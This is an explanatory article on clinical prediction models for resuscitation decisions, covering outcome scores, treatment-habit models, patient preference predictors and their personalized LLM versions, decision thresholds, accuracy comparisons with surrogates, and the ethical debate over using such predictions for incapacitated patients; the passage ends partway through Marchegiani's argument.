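# Predicting patients' treatment choices and relying on algorithmic decision support in medicine

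## What do these models predict, and what is it to defer to one?

Clinical decision support is software that helps a clinician decide what to do for a particular patient by giving a prediction, a warning or a recommendation. It may be a points score in a web calculator, a statistical model running inside the hospital's electronic records, or a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text) that answers in sentences. Familiar tools estimate what condition a patient has or what will happen to them. Since about 2007, researchers have also proposed models that estimate which treatment a patient would choose, mainly for people too ill to say.

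Suppose a 78-year-old man is in hospital with pneumonia and failing kidneys. His heart may stop while he is there, so his doctors have to decide in advance whether the ward team should attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if it does. He will die without CPR, and even with it he will probably die or survive with severe brain damage, but he may also go home in much the same condition as before. If the doctors decide against CPR, they write a do-not-resuscitate order.

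Suppose a screen beside a patient's notes shows 15%. If this is an outcome prediction, it means that about 15 of 100 patients like him who had CPR left hospital in good neurological condition. If it is a forecast of practice, it means that doctors kept CPR as the plan in about 15 of 100 such cases. If it is a preference prediction, it means that about 15 of 100 people like him would want CPR attempted. Accurate models of each kind could give quite different numbers for the same man, and a clinician who mistakes one kind of number for another will misread it however good the model is.

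### Outcome, usual treatment and preference

Two scores, the Swedish PIHCA and its American counterpart GO-FAR 2, estimate the outcome of CPR for patients like him. PIHCA uses nine items, including sepsis, pneumonia, low blood pressure and acute kidney injury. Both scores give the chance that a patient whose heart stops will leave hospital alive and with at most moderate neurological disability. Karim, Piscator and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Validation and comparison of two prearrest prediction scores for in-hospital cardiac arrest*, using records from three Swedish hospitals, where 28% of the patients had that outcome.

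Such a score should be calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities should match observed frequencies. Among patients given a 15% chance of doing well, for example, about 15 in 100 should do well. PIHCA was reasonably calibrated over most of its range. For predictions between about 3% and 12%, somewhat more patients did well than it predicted, though the gap was small enough to be due to chance. An error in this range would matter because doctors most often consider a do-not-resuscitate order for these patients.

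A useful score must distinguish between patients as well as be well calibrated. Assigning 28% to everyone in this study would have been perfectly calibrated but useless. Two common measures of how well a score distinguishes between patients depend on choosing a cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome who score above the cut-off, and specificity is the share of patients without it who score below. With PIHCA's cut-off at 15%, 112 of the 139 patients who did well scored above it (sensitivity 81%), and 168 of the 372 who did badly scored below it (specificity 45%). So more than half of those who did badly also scored above the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off to 3% left only 33 patients below it, 4 of whom did well.

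Karim and colleagues acknowledge another problem with these figures. The data exclude patients who already had a do-not-resuscitate order, and resuscitation teams stop when they judge an attempt hopeless. The recorded outcomes therefore reflect earlier doctors' opinions about who could survive, and a score based on them may reproduce those opinions as if they were facts.

Other models predict the treatment itself. Wang, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *ClinicNet*, trained a model on the records of 57,624 patients to predict the orders that clinicians will place. Turan, Baydemir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions*, compared the answers of ChatGPT and Gemini with the decisions of intensive-care physicians. Both groups scored the models on agreement with clinicians, so a model with a perfect score would repeat all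 of the clinicians' habitual mistakes.

In *Evidence Based Gait Analysis Interpretation Tools (EB-GAIT)*, Schwartz and Georgiadis (2025) describe models they built for their center, which operates on children who have difficulty walking, most of them with cerebral palsy. One set of models estimates the probability that a limb would receive each of twelve operations under the center's past practice, and a separate set predicts the result. They separated the two because a center can consistently choose an operation that works badly. Theirs had a habit of rotating the thigh bone in children whose feet already pointed in a typical direction, with clearly poor results. In a simulation, they allowed that operation only where past practice favored it and the outcome model predicted a worthwhile gain. The share of limbs receiving it fell from 26% to 15%, and the average gain among treated limbs doubled,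 from 6 to 12 points on an index of walking. These simulated results come from the outcome model itself, so they are a reason to run a trial but not yet evidence that children would walk better.

In resuscitation, too, doctors' decisions do not always match predicted outcomes. In *Do-not-attempt-resuscitation decision making*, Alao, Abraham and colleagues (2024) applied the original GO-FAR score to 788 patients in a hospital in the United Arab Emirates who each had a do-not-resuscitate order signed by three consultants. According to the score, 347 of them (44%) had a better than 3% chance of surviving CPR in good condition. A model trained on these consultants' decisions to predict usual treatment would therefore have favored an order for patients whose predicted chance of survival was above the threshold for futility. It is hard to say whether the consultants or the score was right, because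 the score used values from admission and some patients may have worsened before the order. Patients with better scores also died in hospital more often (70% against 56.5%), which hints that the consultants knew something that the score left out, although the order itself may have changed how staff treated these patients.

A model that predicts patients' outcomes can also depend on what their doctors do. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million American hospital admissions, using only demographic and admission details and the first day's billing charges. These data showed which tests a doctor had ordered but not the results. The models still predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, against 0.95 for a published model that had the full record. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly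 chosen patient who died as riskier than one who lived; 0.5 is guessing.) Much of the accuracy that seems to come from information about the patient's body may therefore come from information about what worried the doctor. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how this could mislead a doctor who suspects something grave and orders a test. The result is normal, but the model still rates the patient as high risk because the test was ordered. A doctor who takes that rating as independent confirmation is mistaken, because it reflects the doctor's own suspicion.

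Neither sort of model predicts what the man wants. Whether to attempt CPR is a preference-sensitive decision for him, because there is more than one reasonable option and the choice depends on how he weighs the benefits and harms. If he has capacity, meaning that he can understand, weigh and communicate this particular decision, the doctors can ask him. But Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults lacked capacity when an important decision came up. When a patient lacks capacity, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides for them.

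Funer and Hempeler describe the widely accepted order of standards for surrogates. The surrogate first follows what the patient said or wrote in advance, if it covers the situation. Otherwise, the surrogate uses substituted judgment and tries to decide as the patient would have, based on his values and past choices. If nobody knows anything about these, or the patient never had capacity, the surrogate applies the best-interests standard and chooses what would benefit him most, judged by what a reasonable person would prefer in his circumstances.

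Preference prediction is meant to help with substituted judgment, which means choosing the treatment the patient would have chosen. Surrogates get this wrong in about one case in three. A patient preference predictor (PPP), which the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014, would infer a patient's likely choice from a survey of people similar in age, sex, religion and other characteristics. The personalized version (P4) would use the patient's own emails, medical records or earlier answers. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), who champion the P4, point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that if one treatment were plainly best, doctors could default to it. A predictor is therefore useful only when no treatment is plainly best.

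*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes an experimental agent that predicts whether its user would choose CPR. The prompt instructs a language model to reason from the user's way of life, goals of care, earlier feedback and willingness to trade pain or cost for longer life, to complete a sentence beginning "I think you would choose", and to finish with only a yes or no. That answer includes no probability, so a doctor reading it cannot tell a near-certain inference from a coin toss.

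### When is a chance high enough?

Decision analysis has a rule for turning a probability into a choice. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave the rule its classic form in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the derivation, which adapts easily to CPR.

Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds, in the sense that the patient survives in good condition. Give each result a utility, a number for how good it is by the patient's own lights: G for good survival, F for a failed attempt (including survival with severe brain damage), and D for death with no attempt. The expected utility of attempting CPR is p × G + (1 − p) × F. The utility of not attempting it is D. The attempt is therefore the better choice when

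p × (G − D) > (1 − p) × (D − F).

The difference G − D is the benefit of treating successfully; call it B. The difference D − F is the harm of treating in vain; call it H. Rearranging, the patient should accept when

p > H / (H + B).

Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters, so nobody has to put an absolute value on a life.

Suppose the man on the ward has a neighbor with the same illness and the same 15% chance. The man considers a good survival nine times as good as a failed attempt is bad, so his threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and he accepts. The neighbor dreads dying under chest compressions or living in a nursing home. For her the ratio is only three, so her threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, and she declines. Neither is mistaken about the odds. At 15%, accepting makes sense for a patient only if success is more than about 5.7 times as good to them as failure is bad, and a doctor can't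 learn from an outcome model whether that is true of a given patient.

Even the correct probability of an outcome, given everything knowable before the heart stops, thus leaves open whether to attempt resuscitation. A model that could foresee whether resuscitation would work for a particular patient would settle most cases, since few people want an attempt that is certain to fail, but no score comes close to doing so.

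Real patients divide in this way. Murphy, Burrows and colleagues (1994), in *The influence of the probability of survival on patients' preferences*, interviewed 287 patients aged 60 or over at a geriatrics practice in Denver. Asked to imagine a cardiac arrest during an acute illness, 41% opted for CPR. After they learned that 10 to 17% of patients survive to leave hospital, 22% still did. Many changed their minds, as the rule predicts for anyone who had overestimated survival, but they did not all reach the same answer. The interviewers did not measure how each person weighed harm against benefit, so the result is consistent with the rule but does not test it.

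The rule also shows that a fixed cut-off applies the same value judgment to every patient. A hospital that withheld CPR from everyone with a predicted chance of good survival below 3% would treat all its patients as if a good survival were worth about 32 times the harm of a failed attempt. Some people hold roughly that view. Karim and colleagues similarly argue against fixed cut-offs because a chance that is acceptable in one patient's situation may not be in another's. They add that no cut-off they tried separated survivors from the rest well enough.

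In the rule's original form, p is the probability that the patient has a disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that this version fails when the event that treatment should prevent also defines the disease. Their example is a recurrent blood clot, which the calculation counts twice, once as the probability and again as the harm. They instead take the patient's predisposition as given and compare the untreated risk of a clot with the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of clots it prevents. If a hypothetical drug caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of clots, the threshold would be 2.5%, or 7.5% for a patient who minded a bleed three times as much as a clot. The version for CPR avoids the double counting because its p is the chance of a result and the utilities don't change with p. Its weakness is that F combines a quick death with years of severe disability,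 which patients may fear very differently.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extended the reasoning to cases in which the doctor could order a test first. The doctor should withhold treatment below one probability, treat without testing above a higher one, and test only in between. Similarly, if a better model moved the man's chance from 15% to 20%, his decision would not change, because both figures are above his 10% threshold.

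### Evidence, weight and deference

Suppose that his doctor, before looking at any score, would have put his chance at 5%, and the model gives 15%. How far should the doctor move? A crude but useful picture is a weighted average, in which w is the weight on the model:

final estimate = (1 − w) × doctor's estimate + w × model's estimate.

A doctor who treats the output as one piece of evidence among others might set w at 0.3 and arrive at 8%. A doctor who gives the model more weight than her own view, say 0.8, arrives at 13%. If w is 1, her own view has no effect and the result is 15%. The man's threshold is 10%, so the doctor at 8% would advise against CPR and the doctor at 13% would advise for it, even though the patient, model and values are the same.

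Deference, the last of these, is acting on a model's output in place of one's own judgment because the model produced it. A doctor who rechecks the chart, finds something she had overlooked and changes her estimate to 15% has been persuaded, and she would have noticed if the chart had not supported the model's estimate. A doctor who defers writes down the same number because the model gave it, and would have written down a wrong one just as readily.

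Yes-or-no answers can't be averaged, and for them the degrees of reliance look more like rules about who has to give reasons. Funer and Hempeler report that Rid and Wendler imagined three roles for a preference predictor: an aid to discussion, a weak default that guides care unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default that is set aside only if there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. Even the strong default is not quite deference, since someone still has to look for such a reason.

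How much a clinician gives up by deferring to a model depends on what the model predicts. If she defers to a model that predicts outcomes, she accepts its estimate of a probability, and the patient can still set his own threshold for treatment. A prediction of the usual treatment combines the probability with past clinicians' weighing of benefits and harms, so she accepts both. If the model predicts the patient's preferences, the prediction replaces the surrogate's or doctor's own judgment of what the patient would want.

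People can rely on automated advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such advice without adequate checking, even when it is wrong. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* links it to time pressure and to clinicians' lack of confidence in the task. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring advice that is right, whether because someone distrusts such tools in general or because the advice contradicts a hunch. Appropriate reliance would mean accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which is hard for someone who does not yet know the answer.

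A doctor can defer to a score without showing automation bias if she has thought about when to trust it. For example, she may have compared its record with her own over several hundred patients, found the score better, and decided to use its number. A doctor who copies the number at the end of a long shift has not thought about when to trust it, although on most days the two will write the same thing in the notes.

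## How accurately can a model predict what a patient would choose?

Doctors can check an outcome score against what eventually happened to their patients, but they usually can't check a predicted preference, because the only person who could confirm it can no longer answer. Researchers therefore test preference predictions on people who can still make their own decisions. They describe a hypothetical illness and ask each person whether they would want a given treatment. A relative or a model then predicts the answer without seeing it, and accuracy is the share of predictions that match.

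In a 2006 review, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that surrogates predicted patients' treatment choices correctly about 68% of the time. The review covered 16 studies, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. In a typical scenario, quoted in their 2007 paper *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, a major stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks the patient is unlikely to wake. The question is whether the patient would have wanted the doctor to try to revive them if their heart stopped. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin whom state law would have appointed, and several studies found that physicians did worse than either.

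It is less clear whether discussing treatment beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. The 2006 review found no benefit, but *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two small studies that found one. In one, of 50 pairs, prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in surrogates' accuracy. In the other, of 60 pairs, surrogates who had heard the patient discuss values predicted better than those who had not. Across all the studies in that list, agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

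Much of this spread probably comes from differences in the questions. Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a simple rule based on opinion surveys of Americans. It predicts that every patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and that no patient wants it otherwise. Many scenarios gave no probabilities, so the researchers had to count a hopeful description as a yes and a bleak one as a no. The rule uses nothing about the individual patient, yet it was right in 78.5% of cases, while surrogates answering the same scenarios were right in 78.4%. The surrogates' score was ten points higher than in the full review, which the researchers attributed to easier scenarios, such as a coma or the patient's current health. An accuracy of 78% on one set of questions may thus be no better than 68% on another, so comparing a model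 with surrogates means little unless both are tested on the same people and questions.

### A model trained on Swiss survey answers

Starke and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They present their model as the first working patient preference predictor built with machine learning. They used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe to predict whether each person would want CPR if their heart or breathing stopped.

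The researchers trained three models for different situations. The simplest used only demographic data. A clinical model used information that a hospital would probably have in its electronic records, and a personalized model added richer information about the individual's preferences. Even the personalized model used other people's answers to learn which facts are associated with wanting CPR, so it differs from a program built from one patient's emails.

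The researchers tested the models with fivefold cross-validation. They divided the participants into five groups, trained on four, predicted the answers of the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. All three models predicted the participants' answers better than their partners did.

A few demographic facts let a model predict better than a husband or wife, but a predictor can also be right quite often by giving everyone the more common answer. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, analyzed a closely related sample from the same Swiss survey, in which 65.2% of 1,469 people aged 58 or over wanted resuscitation. Answering "yes" for everybody would therefore have been right about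 65 times in 100, and the best model would add five or six. The share may differ by a few points among the 1,811 participants, which would change the gain accordingly, but the gain still looks modest for a model that had information about each person.

How a test scores relatives also affects how they compare with a model. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older people's knowledge of their partners' wishes, let respondents answer "I have no idea" about medical treatments. If a test counts that answer as an error, a partner who admits ignorance scores lower than a model that guesses. But 41.8% of partners in the study were simply wrong about how much it mattered to the other to choose where to die.

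The baseline also depends on who is asked and what the question is. Swissinfo's *Swiss overestimate survival chances after resuscitation* reports another Swiss survey in which 80% wanted resuscitation. An accuracy of 70.6% would be worse there than guessing "yes" for everyone, though a model trained on those answers would probably score higher. *Misconceptions and do-not-resuscitate preferences of healthcare professionals commonly involved in cardiopulmonary resuscitations* reports that 54.6% of health professionals who often take part in resuscitation would refuse it for themselves, so guessing "yes" for a retired intensive-care nurse could well be wrong.

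### What 29 wrong predictions in 100 mean

A model with 70.6% accuracy makes about 29 wrong predictions in every 100. In some of these, the model predicts that a patient would refuse CPR when he wants it. If his doctors act on that prediction and his heart stops, he dies without the attempt he wanted, and nobody finds out that the prediction was wrong. In others, the model predicts that a patient would accept CPR when she would refuse it. She then goes through an attempt she did not want and may survive with severe brain damage. There is some chance to correct this mistake, because her doctors and family can reconsider her treatment afterward, and if she recovers well she can tell them what to do next time.

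How bad each mistake is also depends on the chance of success. The man with pneumonia and his neighbor each have a 15% chance of surviving in good condition. If the harm of a failed attempt counts as 1 for both of them, a good survival is worth 9 to him and 3 to her. The attempt is worth 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.5 to him, so he loses 0.5 if the model wrongly predicts that he would refuse. It is worth 0.15 × 3 − 0.85 × 1 = −0.4 to her, so she loses 0.4 if the model wrongly predicts that she would accept. The two mistakes are about equally bad at these odds. If his chance were 50%, he would lose 4 from a wrong prediction that he would refuse, eight times as much as at 15%.

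Two models with the same accuracy can make these mistakes in very different proportions. Suppose that 65 of 100 people want CPR. The table compares a rule that always predicts acceptance with two hypothetical models, one that seldom predicts refusal and one that often does.

| | Everyone accepts | Seldom predicts refusal | Often predicts refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 65 | 71 | 71 |
| Wrong "would refuse" | 0 | 2 | 14 |
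| Wrong "would accept" | 35 | 27 | 15 |

If a wrong "would refuse" is three times as bad as a wrong "would accept", the total harm is 35 for the simple rule of treating everyone, 33 for the first model (2 × 3 + 27) and 57 for the second (14 × 3 + 15). The second model then does more harm than the simple rule, although it is right more often. If instead a wrong "would accept" is twice as bad as a wrong "would refuse", the totals are 70 for the simple rule, 56 for the first model and 44 for the second, so the second model does the least harm. Both models are about 71% accurate, so accuracy alone does not determine which one does less harm.

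A model that gives a probability lets its users take this into account. Let q be the predicted probability that the patient would want CPR, and let a wrong "would refuse" be k times as bad as a wrong "would accept". By the same reasoning as for the treatment threshold, withholding CPR on the strength of the prediction makes sense only when

q < 1/(1 + k).

If wrongly withholding CPR is three times as bad as wrongly giving it, the model's output should count as a refusal only when the estimated chance that the patient wants CPR is below 25%. A developer who only maximizes accuracy in effect sets this threshold at 50%.

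Relatives may err more often by choosing too much treatment than too little. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, cite research showing that families often try to prolong a patient's life out of religious belief, guilt or unreasonable hope of improvement. If so, a relative and a model with equal accuracy could be wrong about different patients, and a fair comparison would have to count the two kinds of mistake separately.

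### How to build a predictor for one person

The Swiss models rely on what many people have in common. Supporters of the P4 hope to predict more accurately by using the patient's own material, which can be put into a language model in three main ways.

Earp and colleagues favor fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own writings and records. A language model's output depends on a very large set of numerical weights, which its developers set by training it on general text. Fine-tuning continues this training on the patient's smaller collection of text, adjusting the weights so that the model is more likely to produce what this patient would write. A clinician or relative would then describe the medical situation and ask what the patient would choose. Most people have written little about resuscitation, so the model would have to infer the answer from what they wrote about other things.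 When Earp and colleagues wrote in 2026, they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype, and they offer no accuracy figure of their own for this method.

A simpler method is to put the person's material into the prompt, the text the model receives along with the question, without changing the model's weights. Nolan, Balch and colleagues, in *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, did this for 50 simulated patients, each with five versions of a values profile. Three experts gave the recommendations an average of 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's stated values. The scores were highest when the profile was a short free-text narrative. But no real patient judged the recommendations, so the result shows only that experts found them fairly consistent with an invented person's profile.

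*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* tested a similar agent on 15 real people, aged 41 to 68, who trained it on their preferences across five CPR scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. They agreed with it 86.7% of the time, across at most 75 decisions. The researchers built the agent to find out how people would want to use such a system. The 86.7% is not directly comparable with the Swiss 70.6% because the two figures come from different kinds of test.

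Earp and colleagues concede to their critics that irrelevant changes to a prompt, such as politer phrasing, can alter the prediction. One remedy is to ask the same question in several wordings and combine the answers. That should reduce the effect of any single phrasing, but it doesn't test whether the combined answer matches the patient's.

The third method is to have people work through dilemmas in advance. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a system under development in Singapore that presents structured scenarios and tracks how a person's priorities, such as longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others, shift between them. The choices are meant to reveal trade-offs. If someone repeatedly chooses to give up months of expected life to avoid disability, a model can estimate how many months they would give up and apply that estimate to a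 new case.

Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested whether GPT-4 could predict a patient's choices from sample choices in the prompt. It correctly predicted 70.5% of the remaining choices. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices, barely better than chance, to 64% with ten, and then leveled off. Predictions were more accurate when the two options differed more. What appears to be a conference version of the same work, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, explains that the 50 patients were synthetic. The researchers derived them from real people's choices between cancer treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. Real patients' choices are probably less consistent, so accuracy could well be lower for them.

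A large language model may not be the best tool for predicting a patient's choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested models on dilemmas about which patient should receive a donated kidney. Seeing 20 of a person's decisions made language models little or no better at predicting that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted about 82% of the others correctly, or 76% in a version that allowed for indecision. Twenty answers can therefore reveal a good deal about someone's values, at least when the new questions closely resemble the old ones. But these people were choosing between strangers, and it is an open question whether such answers would help predict what they want for themselves.

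### The 85% figure

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging result in this debate, though it is not a medical study. The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans for two-hour interviews about their lives and opinions. They then gave a language model the full transcript of each interview and told it to imitate that person. The participants and their simulated counterparts answered the same questions, including 177 from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes.

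Earp and colleagues cite this study as showing that a model can predict a person's preferences, attitudes and values with an accuracy of about 85%. The original gives a different meaning to that number. The simulations matched 68.85% of the participants' survey answers. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second:

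68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85.

The simulations got about 31 in 100 answers wrong. They were 85% as accurate as people's own answers two weeks later, which matched their original answers less than 85% of the time.

The adjustment is reasonable for Park and colleagues' purpose, since a model can't be expected to predict an answer that the person changes two weeks later. But a doctor acting on one prediction for one patient needs the unadjusted figure, 68.85%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the Swiss 70.6%, because the survey questions had 3.7 possible answers on average. Random guessing would have been right only 27% of the time, compared with 50% for a yes-or-no question about CPR.

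Simpler simulations that had only a person's age, sex, race and political ideology scored 0.71 on the adjusted scale, or roughly 58% unadjusted, so the interview added about 11 percentage points to unadjusted accuracy. Most of the gain remained when the researchers randomly removed 80% of the transcript (0.79 adjusted) or replaced it with a bullet-point summary (0.83 adjusted), which suggests that a P4 might not need a huge archive of personal material.

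Participants also played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. In predicting these decisions, the simulations with interviews did not have significantly smaller errors than those with demographic facts alone. A treatment decision is more like these games than like an opinion survey in that the person has to live with the result. Earp and colleagues expect success with attitudes to carry over to medical choices, but they acknowledge that they are reasoning by analogy and that researchers still have to test this.

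### What these tests cannot settle

Even a model that predicted every survey answer might not predict what an informed patient would choose. Meier and colleagues asked participants how likely a 70-year-old in Switzerland was to survive CPR outside hospital. The figure is below 8%, but only 9.3% of participants picked the lowest of the four ranges, 0 to 25%. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR, after adjustment for age, health and other characteristics. Meier and colleagues also note that the question offered no alternative such as comfort care, so some people may have said yes to CPR because they feared being abandoned. A model trained on these answers would learn to predict choices that some participants would have reversed after a short talk with a doctor, as many of the Denver patients did after hearing the odds.

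Preferences also change with time. Prince and colleagues cite research in which only about 70% of patients' end-of-life preferences were stable. Suppose that a model correctly predicts the present answer of 71 people in 100, that 30% of people later switch between yes and no, and that they are equally likely to switch whether the model was right or wrong about them. Its accuracy for the later answers is then

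0.71 × 0.70 + 0.29 × 0.30 ≈ 0.58.

The real loss of accuracy may be smaller, since people with strong views are probably easier to predict and less likely to change their minds. Changes of mind can also make a relative's memory of an old conversation, or even a written directive, out of date. *Patient preference predictors revisited* criticizes existing predictors for ignoring how preferences vary with time, clinical setting and relationships.

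A hypothetical scenario may also misrepresent the real decision. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that relatives predict less accurately at the bedside than in these tests, because they are grieving, under stress and trying to absorb medical facts. Stress would not affect a model, but it might also do worse at the bedside because it would have learned from people well enough to fill in a questionnaire. Meier and colleagues warn that their survey may underrepresent the most vulnerable people. Nobody knows whether relatives or models would lose more accuracy in practice.

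Earp and colleagues propose that researchers study people who are about to lose capacity, record their preferences shortly beforehand, and compare these with predictions that use only earlier information. Researchers could ask patients again if they recover. This would test predictions on people who are actually ill and show how relatives' predictions compare with models' for the same patients. But it would leave out many of the patients for whom a predictor matters most, such as those who arrive unconscious with no recorded wishes and die without waking. If a patient who arrived unconscious does wake and says what she would have wanted, the illness may have changed her mind, so her answer does not establish what she would have said the day before.

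## Should a predicted preference guide care for a patient who cannot speak?

A stroke has left a 74-year-old woman unconscious and dependent on a breathing machine. If her doctors keep treating her, she may wake, probably with severe disability. If they stop the machine and keep her comfortable, she will die. She wrote no advance directive, a document saying what treatment someone would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Her daughter expects that she would refuse further treatment, but a preference predictor gives a 70% chance that she would accept further treatment. Even doctors who trusted the model's accuracy could disagree about whether the prediction should guide her care.

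### The case for a predictor and the objection from autonomy

Rid and Wendler gave two reasons in 2014 for building a PPP. If it predicted patients' choices better than relatives do, more patients would get the treatment they would have chosen. It might also spare relatives some distress. Funer and Hempeler cite research in which surrogates felt stress, as well as guilt and doubt about their decisions. A prediction would give them something to go on besides their own memories. But nobody has shown that it would relieve their distress, and a relative who disagreed with the model might feel worse.

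Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, describe a survey in which Wendler and others asked 1,169 people to imagine that a car accident had left them unable to make decisions. Of these, 78.9% supported using a preference predictor and 15.2% opposed it. The question assumed that the predictor would help relatives judge the patient's wishes more accurately, so the answers show support for a predictor that works. Most supporters wanted it only to inform their families, and just 7% of respondents wanted doctors to follow it over a family's objection.

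Some philosophers think that a PPP would fail to respect the patient even when it predicted correctly. They argue that substituted judgment matters because it continues to respect a person's decisions when she can no longer make them, and that people decide for reasons. One woman may refuse a breathing machine because she values her independence, another because of what she saw happen to her sister. A PPP predicts a patient's choice from how most people of her age, education and religion answered a survey, without considering her reasons. In these philosophers' view, doctors who act on the prediction treat her merely as a member of her group, and it is luck if the result suits her. The philosopher Stephen John gives the example of a lifelong observant Catholic who would count her religion, but not her age, as a reason for choosing a treatment. A PPP would use both if both improved its predictions.

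Another critic, Nathaniel Sharadin, compares the PPP to a puzzle from legal theory. A blue bus has killed a man, and one company owns 99% of the blue buses in town. Many legal scholars think that a court should not hold the company liable on this fact alone, though 99% far exceeds the "more likely than not" standard. The figure leaves out everything the company did, such as training its drivers unusually well. Similarly, a statistic about women like the stroke patient leaves out what she herself thought.

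Funer and Hempeler take a further argument from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who hold that writing an advance directive is itself a decision, much as writing a will is, as well as very good evidence of what the patient would choose. Evidence about a person's preferences, however strong, is not a decision by that person, so even a perfect predictor would lack the authority of a directive.

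Wendler and two colleagues have answered the critics by distinguishing the reasons for a treatment decision from the factors that predict what a patient wants. Suppose that people born in the American Midwest refuse aggressive treatment more often than people born in the Northeast. If a doctor withholds treatment after using a model that includes birthplace, her reason is that the patient probably doesn't want it, and the birthplace is only evidence of that. They imagine a patient who disliked her place of birth and wanted nobody to consider it. Including it raises the chance that the prediction is right from 55% to 75%. Leaving it out honors her wish about how the decision is made but makes it much more likely that she gets a treatment she did not want. They argue that the treatment happens to her, whereas her surrogate's reasons for choosing it are not part of her life. They accept, however,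 that a patient's opposition to predictors counts against using one for her.

In the bus case, a court presumes that the defendant is not liable unless the evidence shows otherwise. Wendler and his colleagues say that most decisions for which anyone would want a patient preference predictor carry no such presumption. They make an exception for CPR, which hospital teams attempt unless there is clear reason to think that the patient opposed it. The comparison with the court therefore still partly applies to CPR, and a statistic alone looks like a poor ground for a do-not-resuscitate order.

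Their reply is most convincing when nobody knows anything about the patient. Doctors who refuse to use the statistic must still guess, and they will also draw on what people in general want. Buchanan and Brock may well be right about directives, but their argument is no reason to prefer the daughter's opinion to the model's prediction, since her opinion is not her mother's decision either.

### A model of one person

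Like the patient preference predictor (PPP), the personalized version (P4) predicts what a patient would want, but it uses the patient's own material. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, begin with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state six months after her heart stopped. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A PPP might show that most young women like her would want it to stop, while a P4 might predict from her own writing and past choices that she would want it to continue.

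Earp and colleagues argue that the P4 answers much of the autonomy objection because its evidence comes from the patient. It should also help people whose views are unusual for their group, since a PPP will tend to predict their preferences incorrectly. Earp and colleagues want the P4 to estimate how certain the patient was and how she would have wanted the decision made, since some people care more about sparing their families the choice than about which treatment they receive.

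Earp and colleagues answer the criticism that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons by arguing that we don't ask this of relatives. If a husband remembers his wife saying last month that she would want tube feeding, doctors can respect her by acting on his report even if he doesn't know why she said it. The comparison is fair when a P4 repeats a preference the patient once stated, but weaker when it infers one she never stated, which is when her family would most need a P4.

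### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, turns this difficulty into an argument against the whole proposal:

1. A P4 has two aims. It should predict what the patient would have chosen, and the prediction should rest on evidence of her own values, since that is its advantage over a PPP.
2. Her records either contain such evidence or they don't. It has to bear directly on the decision, as a remark about life support would, or a religious belief about it.
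3. If the records contain it, her family and doctors could look at it themselves and don't need the P4. They would also learn more that way, because fine-tuning discards whom she was talking to, when, and whether she was joking.
4. If the records don't contain it, the model still gives an answer, which can only come from patterns in the general text that it learned from first. It then works like a PPP, but it looks personal and so misleads the people who read it.

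Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and will be paralyzed if she lives. In one version, Alice had messaged a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than being paralyzed and on a machine. The P4 correctly predicts that she would refuse life support, which anyone could have learned from the message. In another version, her records contain nothing about her wishes, and the P4 predicts that she wants to stay on life support.

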